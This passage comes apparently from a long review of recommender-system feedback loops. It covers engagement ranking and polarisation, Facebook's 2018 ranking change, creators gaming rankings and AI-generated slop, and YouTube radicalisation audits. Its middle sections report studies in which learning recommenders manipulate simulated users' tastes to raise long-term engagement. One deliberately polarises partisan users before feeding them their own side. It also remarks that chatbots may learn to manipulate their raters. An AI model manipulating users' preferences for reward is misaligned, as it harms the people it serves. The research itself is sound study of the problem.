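The outcome depends on who likes and shares articles. In the main version of the model, people with more extreme views like and share more. Raising η from 0 to 100 then splits the clicks into two clusters, one on each side of the truth. Misinformation, which Germano and colleagues measure as the average distance between clicked articles and the truth, rises from 2.4 to 3.6, and polarisation rises from 1.8 to 2.8.

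The model exaggerates how much more likely extremists are than moderates to like or share anything. In its simplest form, the probability that a person ever does so is zero at the exact centre, 39% at one standard deviation from it, and 86% at two. In the later experiment, the corresponding probability ranged only from about 30% to 50%, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

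Total engagement also rises with η, so a platform that wants engagement would choose a high value. Nobody in the model intends to mislead or divide anyone. The harm falls on third parties, because one person's share changes what the next person sees. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest taxing platforms for each like or share to make a high bonus less profitable.

### When the loop favours the centre

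The same model gives the opposite result if moderates like and share as readily as everyone else. Most people's views lie near the middle, so more readers agree with moderate articles closely enough to share them. Raising η from 0 to 100 then reduces polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3 and the average distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7, while engagement still goes up. The engagement bonus therefore amplifies whatever the most active users like, whether or not it is extreme.

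The worked example leads to a similar conclusion. If readers liked or shared both articles half the time, each would earn 5,100 points, and the bonus would leave the order unchanged. A shared list would then have, on average, the same ranking as with clicks alone, which put centrist news on top in the experiment.

Equal engagement is realistic for some subjects. Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues of more than 10 million American Facebook users. Shares of political and other "hard" news came disproportionately from the ideological extremes, but shares of sport, entertainment and travel news did not. A popularity ranking may therefore help people find good restaurants, even if the same formula distorts their political news. The formula isn't specific to politics, though. If viewers of the quarrel on the train share it more readily than viewers of a calmer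 video share theirs, the quarrel gains in the ranking in the same way.

Personalisation has a different effect. In the economic model, it increases polarisation even when everyone engages equally, because each side sees more of its own news. It has little effect on the average distance from the truth, since it mostly swaps clicks between the two sides.

That distance is a fair measure of misinformation only if the truth lies about midway between the camps, as the main version of the model assumes. If the truth lies far to one side, many well-informed people hold views that look extreme, and they like and share many articles. A higher bonus can then bring people closer to the truth, while a ranking that always favoured moderate articles would fail.

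D'Ignazi and colleagues propose testing these conditions on Wikipedia, Reddit and Bluesky, where earlier research suggests that political sorting and engagement work differently. If the theory is right, amplification should be weaker on platforms where the most active users are less extreme.

### Surveys from Italy and the United States

To find out whether such a loop had affected people's politics, Germano and colleagues studied Facebook's 2018 switch to Meaningful Social Interactions. They treated the switch as an increase in η and, because it favoured exchanges between friends, in personalisation too.

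The Italian data came from 26,558 interviews that the polling company Ipsos conducted between June 2017 and June 2018. The study compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after the change in January 2018. The share of internet users who placed themselves outside the moderate positions rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to the other group. Before the change, 36% of all respondents placed themselves outside those positions. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, and the difference was statistically significant from the third month.

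The "non-moderate" category is broad because it includes anyone who chose "left" or "right" over "centre-left" or "centre-right". The survey did not ask about Facebook, so internet use serves as a proxy. This is reasonable but imprecise, since Facebook had about 34 million monthly users in Italy, nearly 80% of the country's internet users.

Italy also held a general election in March 2018, after a campaign fought partly online. The estimate grows slightly when the researchers leave out January to March, but leaving out those months does not remove any lasting effect the campaign had on people who followed it online.

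The researchers also report a rise in affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth toward their own political side and toward the other. They inferred warmth from how likely respondents said they were to vote for each party. The article's text gives an increase of about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large, but its table gives an increase of 0.067 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The smaller figure fits the reported estimates.

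The American comparison addresses the question more directly, because the Pew Research Center had asked people which social media they used. Across 11,234 responses from 2016 to 2019, Facebook users became 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to call themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative", relative to users of other social media. Before the change, 19% of respondents had chosen one of these labels. However, one of the four estimates is not statistically significant by the usual standards. Pew also asked about social media only at irregular intervals, so it is hard to check whether the groups were already diverging in their politics.

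Both comparisons are consistent with the theory, but neither isolates the effect of the ranking. They compare group averages, so a change in who relied on Facebook or the internet could produce the same pattern. They also include no record of what respondents saw, so they cannot link a change in someone's answers to more extreme news in that person's feed. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that randomised experiments on Facebook in 2020 found no significant change in political attitudes. They suggest that three months may have been too short, and that changing the feeds of a few users may miss the effects of changing everyone's.

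### Loops that do not settle

In both models of ranking, the order of the articles changes but people's tastes stay fixed, so the loop can bring an article more readers but cannot make anyone want it more. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2019 theoretical paper by Ray Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind, instead lets a user's interest in an item change in response to what the system shows. It calls the loop degenerate if that interest eventually moves without limit away from its starting point.

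In a model by Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest can grow without limit, whereas an item in a fixed list can rise no higher than first place. A user who responds well to an item sees more like it, becomes more interested, and responds even better. Jiang and colleagues found that a system could slow this process by continually showing some items at random and steadily adding new items to the pool. Platforms already use some exploration to learn about new videos, but that amount may not be enough to keep a user's interests from narrowing.

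## When a system can score higher by changing its users

In the model by Jiang and colleagues, a user's interests change as a side effect of what the system shows. A system could also learn to change people's tastes because doing so raises its reward. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, either because the platform has more material for them or because people click more when they hold them strongly. A system that moved users toward such tastes would get more engagement without getting better at finding what they originally wanted.

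### Recommendation as a decision process

Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent choices made in sequence. The user's tastes are the state, a recommendation is the action, and engagement is the reward. The next state depends on the action, since what a person watches today may affect what she enjoys tomorrow. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a system to choose these actions. The discount factor (γ) sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next click matters, while with γ near 1, a click next month counts almost as much as a click now.

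Suppose a user has a 50% chance of finishing a gardening video and a 30% chance of finishing a video of a quarrel. One quarrel video raises her chance of finishing the next one to 80%, while gardening videos don't change her tastes.

| Recommendations | Expected views, step 1 | Expected views, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, then gardening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quarrel, then quarrel | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

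A system that maximises the next view picks gardening both times. One that maximises total views shows the quarrel first, giving up 0.2 of a view now to gain 0.3 later. If later views are discounted by a factor γ, showing the quarrel first still gives a higher total whenever γ is above two thirds.

Over more recommendations, even a weaker influence on the user can raise the system's score. If one quarrel raised her chance of watching the next one to only 60%, starting with quarrels would get fewer views over two recommendations and break even over three. Over 100 recommendations, it would get 59.7 views on average, compared with 50 otherwise.

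A real system records people's clicks but can't observe the tastes behind them. It can still learn to influence those tastes if certain sequences of recommendations tend to produce more clicks later.

### Short-sighted training can still reward influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether training a system only on immediate rewards keeps it from changing its users to score higher. In the paper's terms, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would improve its performance, and the incentive is hidden if training does not lead the system to act on it.

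One test was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next, so a learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate. Simple learners behaved this way. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each still trained only on immediate rewards, because selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

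Even without selection, Q-learning, a common method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ set to zero. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it was often cooperating when the reward from earlier cooperation arrived.

Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulated news service. Showing a type of article increased a user's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. By the end, the user base typically consisted of a single type of user. A service can thus improve its accuracy without changing anyone's interests, by driving away the users it predicts badly.

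The researchers built both effects into the simulation, so it shows only that the training method can strengthen them. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

Platforms' routine tests of new versions are also a form of selection. If a company keeps whichever version has the most active users after a month, it selects for effects that take a month to appear, even if its model predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study such tests, which select far less often than their simulation did.

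### A system that polarised its simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions or tastes to increase long-term engagement. Formally, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it has learned to make a different recommendation than it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences.

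The researchers trained a Q-learning system on five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. They assumed that each post from the opposing side would, on average, make a partisan user more likely to click posts from her own side, up to a limit of 75%.

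For roughly the first quarter of the session, the system showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts to infer their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and switched to left-wing posts for the second half, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user received posts that suited him, because the simulation included no way to polarise him.

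The system learned the two-step strategy by itself, but only because the simulation allowed it to work. The strategy earned about as much reward as a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one. To Kasirzadeh and Evans, this makes the result more worrying, because training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy even though a less manipulative one would have done about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that a platform could avoid such strategies without losing much reward, at least in a setting this simple.

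### Estimating the change before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that companies predict how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. Their method trains a model on past recommendations and choices, infers how users' tastes develop, and simulates the same users under a new recommender. They tested it on artificial users, whose true tastes they knew. Following an assumption from economics, those users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the system to offer. Some tastes also made users more predictable and therefore more profitable.

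The researchers scored each system's recommendations against three sets of tastes: the ones users ended up with, the ones they had at the start, and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. They treated the last two as "safe" baselines. They rewarded another system for scoring well on all three, which penalised it for moving users away from the safe tastes.

| Tastes used for scoring | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
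|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes under the system itself | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system had the highest engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. An ordinary engagement figure would not show this, because it reflects users' tastes at the time of measurement. The short-sighted system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less.

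The penalty largely fixed the problem, but engagement fell by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. Their prediction method ranked the long-horizon systems correctly but understated the harm, giving one unpenalised system a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. They also say they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ.

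### Opinion models with a recommender in the loop

Another group of studies starts from a formula for how people's opinions change and adds a recommender to it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use a very simple version:

new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × position of the recommended item

Opinions run from 0 to 1, and α is how strongly an item influences the user. The recommender shows items at position 1 to anyone above 0.5 and items at position 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, someone who starts at 0.55 reaches about 0.84 after ten items, while someone who starts at 0.45 falls to about 0.16. The gap between them grows from 0.10 to nearly 0.70, although the rule involves no planning or learning.

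De Pasquale and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the recommendations with items from random positions. Opinions fluctuated instead of settling at the extremes, and the groups stayed closer together, but engagement fell somewhat. The remedy has a limited effect, since by their formula a user whose opinion stays above 0.5 would still average about 0.9.

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates 500 users with opinions from −1 to 1. Users watch videos they agree with for longer, and the longer they watch a video, the further their opinions move toward it. The recommender learns from likes and watching time, and also promotes videos that are popular with all users.

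When only the two extreme positions were available, users watched and liked more than 90% of what they could, and the population became highly polarised. Adding a neutral video reversed the polarisation, because the video went viral and drew opinions toward the centre. With eleven or more evenly spaced positions, people found videos close to their existing views, and their opinions changed little. But with 21 positions and a recommender that rarely departed from what had worked before, a mostly neutral population became about 34% more polarised on the researchers' measure, while populations that were already polarised became slightly less so.

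The success of neutral content depends heavily on the formula for watch time. Users watch half of any neutral video, whatever their opinion, and in the main simulations they are very easily influenced. A user whose opinion starts at 0.8 would fall to 0.44 after one neutral video, a far larger change than we should expect from a real clip. A video at −1 would barely move the same user, who would skip nearly all of it. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that their treatment of neutral content needs work. They found similar but much smaller effects with less impressionable users.

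These models also contradict the one by Kasirzadeh and Evans. If people move toward whatever they see, showing right-wing posts to a left-wing user would make her more moderate, and the polarising strategy would fail. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the opposite, based on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. Both reactions may occur in different people, but the simulations cannot show which is more common.

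Two papers study recommenders that plan over an unlimited future. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models a recommender that is rewarded for engagement and penalised for harmful changes in opinion, and derives conditions under which opinions settle at a single stable outcome. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) examines what happens when those conditions fail. The recommendations that are best by the system's own objective may then leave opinions unstable, or no best recommendations may exist. Long-term planning therefore does not by itself lead to extreme opinions, and much depends on how the system weighs engagement against its side effects.

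### Has it happened on a real platform?

None of these studies shows a deployed recommender that learned to accept less engagement now in order to change its users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

It is unclear how many platforms use training methods that could lead a system to change its users. Carroll and colleagues describe a sharp rise in interest in reinforcement learning for recommendation, led by YouTube and Meta among others, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook had begun to adopt it. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues called these methods largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. A company may also use reinforcement learning for a narrow task, such as deciding how often to send notifications, without using it to plan users' feeds months ahead.

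Short-sighted systems are the more immediate concern because they can change users' tastes without any incentive to do so. The rule used by De Pasquale and colleagues pushes people to extremes by giving them more of what they already like. A system that plans ahead could also show people things they dislike now because doing so raises its score later. Making a system short-sighted may remove the incentive to change tastes, but it does not remove the side effects.

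It would also prevent the system from learning which recommendations keep people coming back. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore see the danger as the combination of long-term planning with engagement as the measure of success. Chatbots can combine the two as well, and a model may learn to manipulate the people who rate it.

A convincing test on a real platform would randomly assign users to short-horizon and long-horizon versions of a feed, then later offer both groups the same selection of items. If the groups chose differently, that would be evidence that the feed had changed their preferences. It would be harder to show that the system had learned to change preferences to raise its score, because that would require evidence that its recommendations depended on their effect on users' later tastes.

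### Harmful changes and ordinary learning

People's tastes change all the time, often for the better. Few people would call it manipulation if the two-step example used chess lessons instead of quarrels, yet the numbers would be the same. The user would still be reluctant at first and keen afterwards, and the far-sighted system would still score higher.

The definition by Kasirzadeh and Evans identifies influence that a system has learned to use, but not whether that influence is harmful. A good chess tutor who sets dull exercises early on because of their effect on what the pupil will enjoy later would also count as tampering with the pupil.

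Carroll and colleagues compare users' tastes under a system with their original tastes and with the tastes they would have under random recommendations. The first comparison treats every change as suspect, including a new interest that someone is glad to have found. The second allows for some change, but a random feed also influences people, and what it shows depends on what creators have uploaded. They accept that their method will flag some harmless systems, and they treat a large shift as a reason to investigate further.

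Krueger and colleagues suggest looking at how a change in users comes about. They see no reason to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence, but repeated exposure can make a false story seem more believable without giving anyone a reason to believe it. They also mention influence that users would not endorse. Asking users whether they endorse a change is a sensible check, but someone who has come to love quarrels may approve of the change for that very reason. It would be more informative to ask users beforehand what they would like to become interested in, and to compare their answers with what the feed later led them to watch.

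## How creators adapt to the ranking

A feed can drift even if the ranking formula and the audience's tastes stay the same, because creators change what they upload. Suppose the video of the quarrel on the train gets a hundred times more views than anything its maker had posted before. She may look for another quarrel to film or stage one, and other people may copy her. The platform then has more videos of quarrels to recommend, and users are likely to see more of them.

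### YouTube's reply girls

In early 2012, YouTube users could post a video as a response to someone else's. The recommendation system weighted these responses so heavily that a response to a popular video appeared near the top of the suggestions almost automatically. The women who became known as reply girls used this to reach large audiences. They uploaded short, often irrelevant comments on popular videos, with "Re:" before the original title. The thumbnail usually showed the woman's cleavage. Many people clicked and then pressed the dislike button, but the system counted a dislike as engagement and ranked the video higher.

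YouTube also paid creators whose videos drew many views. By one estimate, Alejandra Gaitan, who posted as TheReplyGirl, earned about $100 per video and close to $1,000 for the most popular ones. Other women imitated her. Megan Lee Heart, who said she had started her own series to mock Gaitan, claimed to have made $80,000.

### From views to watch time

In March 2012 YouTube began to recommend fewer videos that people abandoned after a few seconds. In a blog post later that year, YouTube explained that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. The new system favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. That autumn YouTube started to rank search results by time watched as well.

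Reply girls were only part of the problem. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who took over search and recommendations in early 2011, says his team had trained the system to maximise clicks. Views surged, but the team then noticed that users were hopping from video to video instead of finishing long ones.

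After YouTube shifted its emphasis from clicks to time spent watching, the average time spent on each video rose from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95, according to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*. The average had already risen from 2.96 minutes in March 2011, so the new ranking cannot explain the whole trend. Softpedia also reported that total viewing time fell, while YouTube wrote in a later post that it rose immediately.

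Creators adapted again, according to YouTube's post. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that these tactics might backfire. Will Video for Food, a creator's blog, cited daily video diarists who had already learned the value of length and had loyal audiences watching 10 to 15 minutes a day.

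Ranking by watch time penalises videos with misleading thumbnails, but it still rewards conspiracy theories that hold people's attention. By 2019 YouTube was looking for a measure of "quality watch time", though it had not yet settled how the measure would work. Fortune (2019) reported that it could help the company hold back inappropriate videos and those popular with small, active communities with extreme views.

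### A model of competing creators

Reply girls put little effort into anything but the thumbnail, but many creators combine good work with a lurid headline. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can do both. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of "gaming tricks", g, such as clickbait or offensive wording. In one version of the model:

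engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. It is always below 1, so tricks are the easier way to gain engagement. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the user's benefit from an item made with no effort. Among items whose benefit to the user is at least zero, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement. The creator of that item earns 1, and every creator's effort is subtracted from their payoff whether or not anyone sees their work.

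Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy alone. Creators choose their level of effort at random, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable level. Creators who put any effort into quality add clickbait tricks until the user is only just willing to stay. More tricks therefore require higher quality, so the items with the most tricks are also the best made. The proof assumes that all users tolerate tricks equally and that tricks take some effort.

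With two creators, t = 1 and α = 0, the user accepts an item only if its quality is at least as high as its amount of tricks, so creators choose equal amounts of both. An amount g of each costs (1 + γ)g, and creators have no reason to spend more than the payment of 1. In equilibrium, each creator picks g uniformly at random between 0 and 1/(1 + γ). The higher of the two picks averages two thirds of the maximum, so the average quality the user sees is (2/3)/(1 + γ).

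| What the platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, tricks free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, tricks half the cost of quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Making tricks more expensive thus lowers quality, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less money left for better work. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might raise quality by publishing their formulas, which would save creators the effort of finding out what works. But higher quality may not benefit users. In the first row of the table, it comes with just enough extra tricks to cancel out the gain.

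Ranking by engagement can serve users worse than recommending items at random. If all users have the same tolerance and would get some benefit from an effortless item (α above zero), random selection is always better for them in this version of the model, because it gives creators no reason to use tricks. In a related version where users differ in tolerance, either method can be better.

The platform may not gain from ranking by engagement either. If users' tolerance varies widely, each creator does best by aiming at one group, and a smaller potential audience justifies less investment. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which this effect is so strong that ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement. A platform would struggle to rank by quality in practice because it cannot observe quality directly.

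Researchers tested whether tricks and quality go together, using data that Milli and colleagues released in 2023 from their Twitter audit of 1,730 participants. They treated an author's anger as the trick and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. However, likes are a poor measure of quality, and the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes.

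The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Clickbait works largely because users cannot judge an item before they click. The reply girls' viewers learned what a video contained only after clicking on it, so the videos did not need any quality to compensate for the thumbnail.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), by Hron and colleagues, models creators competing for limited attention. In this model, a system that explores a lot encourages broadly appealing content, while one that explores little encourages creators to specialise. Exploration may therefore influence what creators make as well as what the system learns.

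### Have creators and parties changed what they post?

Some European political parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better under Facebook's 2018 ranking change, according to internal company documents reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021). One internal report mentioned parties "that have shifted to the negative" and raised concerns about the long-term effects on democracy. According to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), a Facebook team heard such complaints on a research trip to the European Union, which it wrote up in April 2019. Polish parties told the team of a "social civil war" online.

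These are first-hand accounts of why parties changed their messages, given to a company that had little interest in hearing them. But politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for campaigns they chose to run, and their accounts can't replace a count of negative posts before and after the change.

Kevin Reuning and his co-authors found that total shares of posts by local Republican parties in the United States doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Democratic parties were posting more often at the time, so the shift was in reach rather than the number of posts. The researchers thought Facebook's ranking change was a possible cause but said it was difficult to be sure.

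LinkedIn has experimental evidence that feedback affects how much creators post. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) reports a positive correlation between the feedback members received and how much they posted later. LinkedIn then changed its ranking to direct more feedback to creators who were likely to be encouraged by it, and posting rose in its online experiments. This supports the first step of the mechanism, that creators respond to attention, but the experiments measured how much people posted, not how sensational their posts were.

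Experiments on users' feeds usually miss how creators respond to ranking. If researchers switch a few thousand people to a chronological feed, creators still write for everyone else's ranked feed, so both groups see posts written with the ranking in mind. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that many publishers say they react to ranking in ways that such experiments do not capture. The paper puts the typical effect of ranking changes on outcomes such as well-being and polarisation at less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. That figure excludes any effect ranking has by changing what creators make.

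### Payment for engagement

Payment gives creators another reason to seek attention. In 2023, X began sharing advertising revenue with creators, based on ads shown in the replies to their posts. In late 2024, it switched to paying them for engagement from its paying subscribers. Under either rule, a creator who starts an argument can earn money when others join in. The rules alone are not evidence that creators became more provocative, since many would post for attention or political influence without being paid.

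*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about "AI slop", argues that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram help to fund it by paying creators. Slop is mass-produced, low-quality material made with generative AI. Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, surveyed 15,000 of YouTube's most popular channels and found 278 that contained only slop. *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, an article on the survey, reports that together these channels earn an estimated $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each. The top earner, an Indian channel about a monkey in absurd situations, makes an estimated $4.25 million, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*.

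### Mass-produced AI video

Generative AI lets creators make many videos quickly and see which succeed. Suppose one video in 1,000 becomes a hit, however much work went into it. Someone who makes one a week has about a 5% chance of a hit in a year, while someone who generates 20 a day can expect about seven hits. If a platform explores by giving every new video a trial audience, this may help the second person, because each video gets that audience however long it took to make.

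The tools are still getting faster. After the language model Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, more people began using it to write programs that draw explanatory videos frame by frame. *After One-Click Video* (2026), written by makers of science videos, reports that a five-minute video used to take them five days and that they now make three to five a day, with one of them checking each. Fast production doesn't have to be careless, but slop producers can save more time by skipping the checks.

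*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion AI videos with specialised text-to-video services in 2026. Many of these will never appear in a feed. The lower figure comes mainly from companies' own disclosures, and Grok Imagine alone accounts for more than half of it.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results on TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, but only 13 Instagram posts did. Of 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose ten most recent posts all consisted of AI-generated imagery. Stanusch and colleagues call these "agentic AI accounts", although a person could run one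 by hand.

Some of the accounts repeat one idea with small changes, such as Donald Trump as a toddler, while others try one trend after another. A third type combines stock footage with AI-written stories, often about misery or mysteries. The researchers say these accounts are "gaming" the ranking by posting in quantity, hoping that a few videos go viral, because views can bring in money. They found no strong link between AI imagery and a higher place in TikTok's search results, so the large share of AI videos may reflect the volume of uploads more than any advantage in the ranking, though users shared AI videos about 1.15 times as often as others.

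New users may see even more of this material. In *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing counted 294 AI slop videos among the first 500 that TikTok showed a new account in May 2026 (59%). In an earlier test on YouTube Shorts, the figure was 104 of 500 (21%). Kapwing also checked the featured videos for popular hashtags and found that slop made up 34% of health videos and 57% of children's videos, but only about 1% of fashion videos.

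These figures show how much slop appeared in Kapwing's feeds, but not whether the platforms amplified it, because Kapwing did not measure how much slop each platform holds. It tested the platforms months apart, with one account on each, and its staff decided what counted as low quality. One heading in Kapwing's report also puts the share at "one in three", although the count is 59%.

AI slop is often silly rather than extreme, but some of it misleads. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that AI-generated material made up 24% of the misinformation it identified on TikTok and 19% on YouTube.

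### What the platforms changed

TikTok asks creators to label realistic AI content and lets users choose to see less of it. In Stanusch and colleagues' two rounds of data collection, 58% and 41% of the AI videos on TikTok had no label or other disclosure. Labelled and unlabelled AI videos did not differ significantly in engagement, so better labelling may do little to make slop less rewarding for creators.

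YouTube has gone further. In July 2025 it updated its rules to identify "mass-produced and repetitious" videos more reliably. In January 2026 it closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and nearly five billion views, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. Critics said the crackdown also caught legitimate creators who do not show their faces. YouTube cannot ban all AI video, because it promotes its own AI tools. More than a million channels used such tools in December 2025, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026). The company therefore has to judge which of their videos are worth recommending.

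## Do recommendations lead to more extreme political content?

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She had noticed that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist videos. *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, quotes her explanation that YouTube's algorithm seemed to have learned that people are drawn to more extreme material than they started with. This became known as the rabbit-hole claim.

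The early evidence that recommendations lead to more extreme political content was thin. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, wrote a program that searched YouTube for "Trump" or "Clinton" and collected the recommendations that a viewer with no history would get. They tended to favour the candidate in the search, but as Noahpinion points out, a bias toward one candidate is not the same as extremism or radicalisation. *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2015) found that people who watched an extreme-right video were likely to be offered more of them, but that is little evidence of what happens to people who start with something milder.

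Kevin Roose of the New York Times also wrote in 2019 that he had heard countless versions of a personal story in which an aimless young man visits YouTube and falls in with far-right creators (quoted in Reason, 2022). Roose added that some of these men found the videos by accident and others went looking for them. Recommendations could explain how the first group found the videos, but probably not the second.

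Taken literally, the claim that recommendations lead to more extreme political content means that each recommended video is more extreme than the last, and that people who start with moderate videos are led toward extreme ones. Long sessions should then contain more extreme material than short ones. Researchers can test these predictions by looking at what people see, without knowing whether anyone's opinions changed.

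### YouTube's 2019 change

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, those that nearly break its rules. In June it claimed that people were spending 50% less time watching such videos through recommendations. By December it said the drop was 70% for recommendations from channels that users did not subscribe to.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, note that nobody had independently checked these figures using data on people's behaviour. The 70% figure also leaves out recommendations from channels that people subscribe to, which matter a great deal. Outsiders cannot rebuild the earlier system, so what each study can show depends on when its data were collected.

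### Comment trails and anonymous viewers

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted 281 of the channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "alt-lite" denies being white supremacist but entertains related ideas, while the "alt-right" supports ideas such as a state for white people only. The other 68 channels belonged to media companies and served as a comparison.

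The researchers used comments to follow people from year to year. They began with people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos in 2017. About 12% of those they could still track in 2018, or more than 60,000 people, had gone on to comment on alt-right videos. Roughly 5% of people who had commented only on media channels had done the same. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the two milder communities.

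Commenting is a reasonable sign of sympathy here, since only 5 of 900 randomly chosen comments criticised the video. But the comments do not show why people moved toward the alt-right, and the analysis did not track people who left it for milder channels.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined the recommender itself by recording its suggestions between May and July 2019, without logging in, and simulating viewers who clicked on them at random. At the time, YouTube recommended channels as well as videos. A viewer who started at an alt-lite channel had about a 4% chance of reaching an alt-right channel within five clicks on recommended channels. With recommended videos, the chance was about 0.05%. Even this is an overestimate, because the simulation ignored the more than three quarters of recommendations that led to videos outside the sample. No recommendation led directly from a media channel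 to an alt-right one.

Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, by contrast, concluded in December 2019 that the algorithm actively discourages people from visiting extremist content. They categorised nearly 800 political channels, recorded the recommendations an anonymous visitor would get, and found that these favoured mainstream media and cable news. McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, objects that their conclusion holds only for new users without a viewing history, when the main purpose of a recommender is to adapt to the individual.

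The recommendation data of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues have the same weakness. The two papers' findings on recommendations are more alike than their conclusions suggest, since both found little that would lead an anonymous viewer from mainstream news to the far right. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' evidence of people moving toward the alt-right came from users' comments.

### What people actually watched

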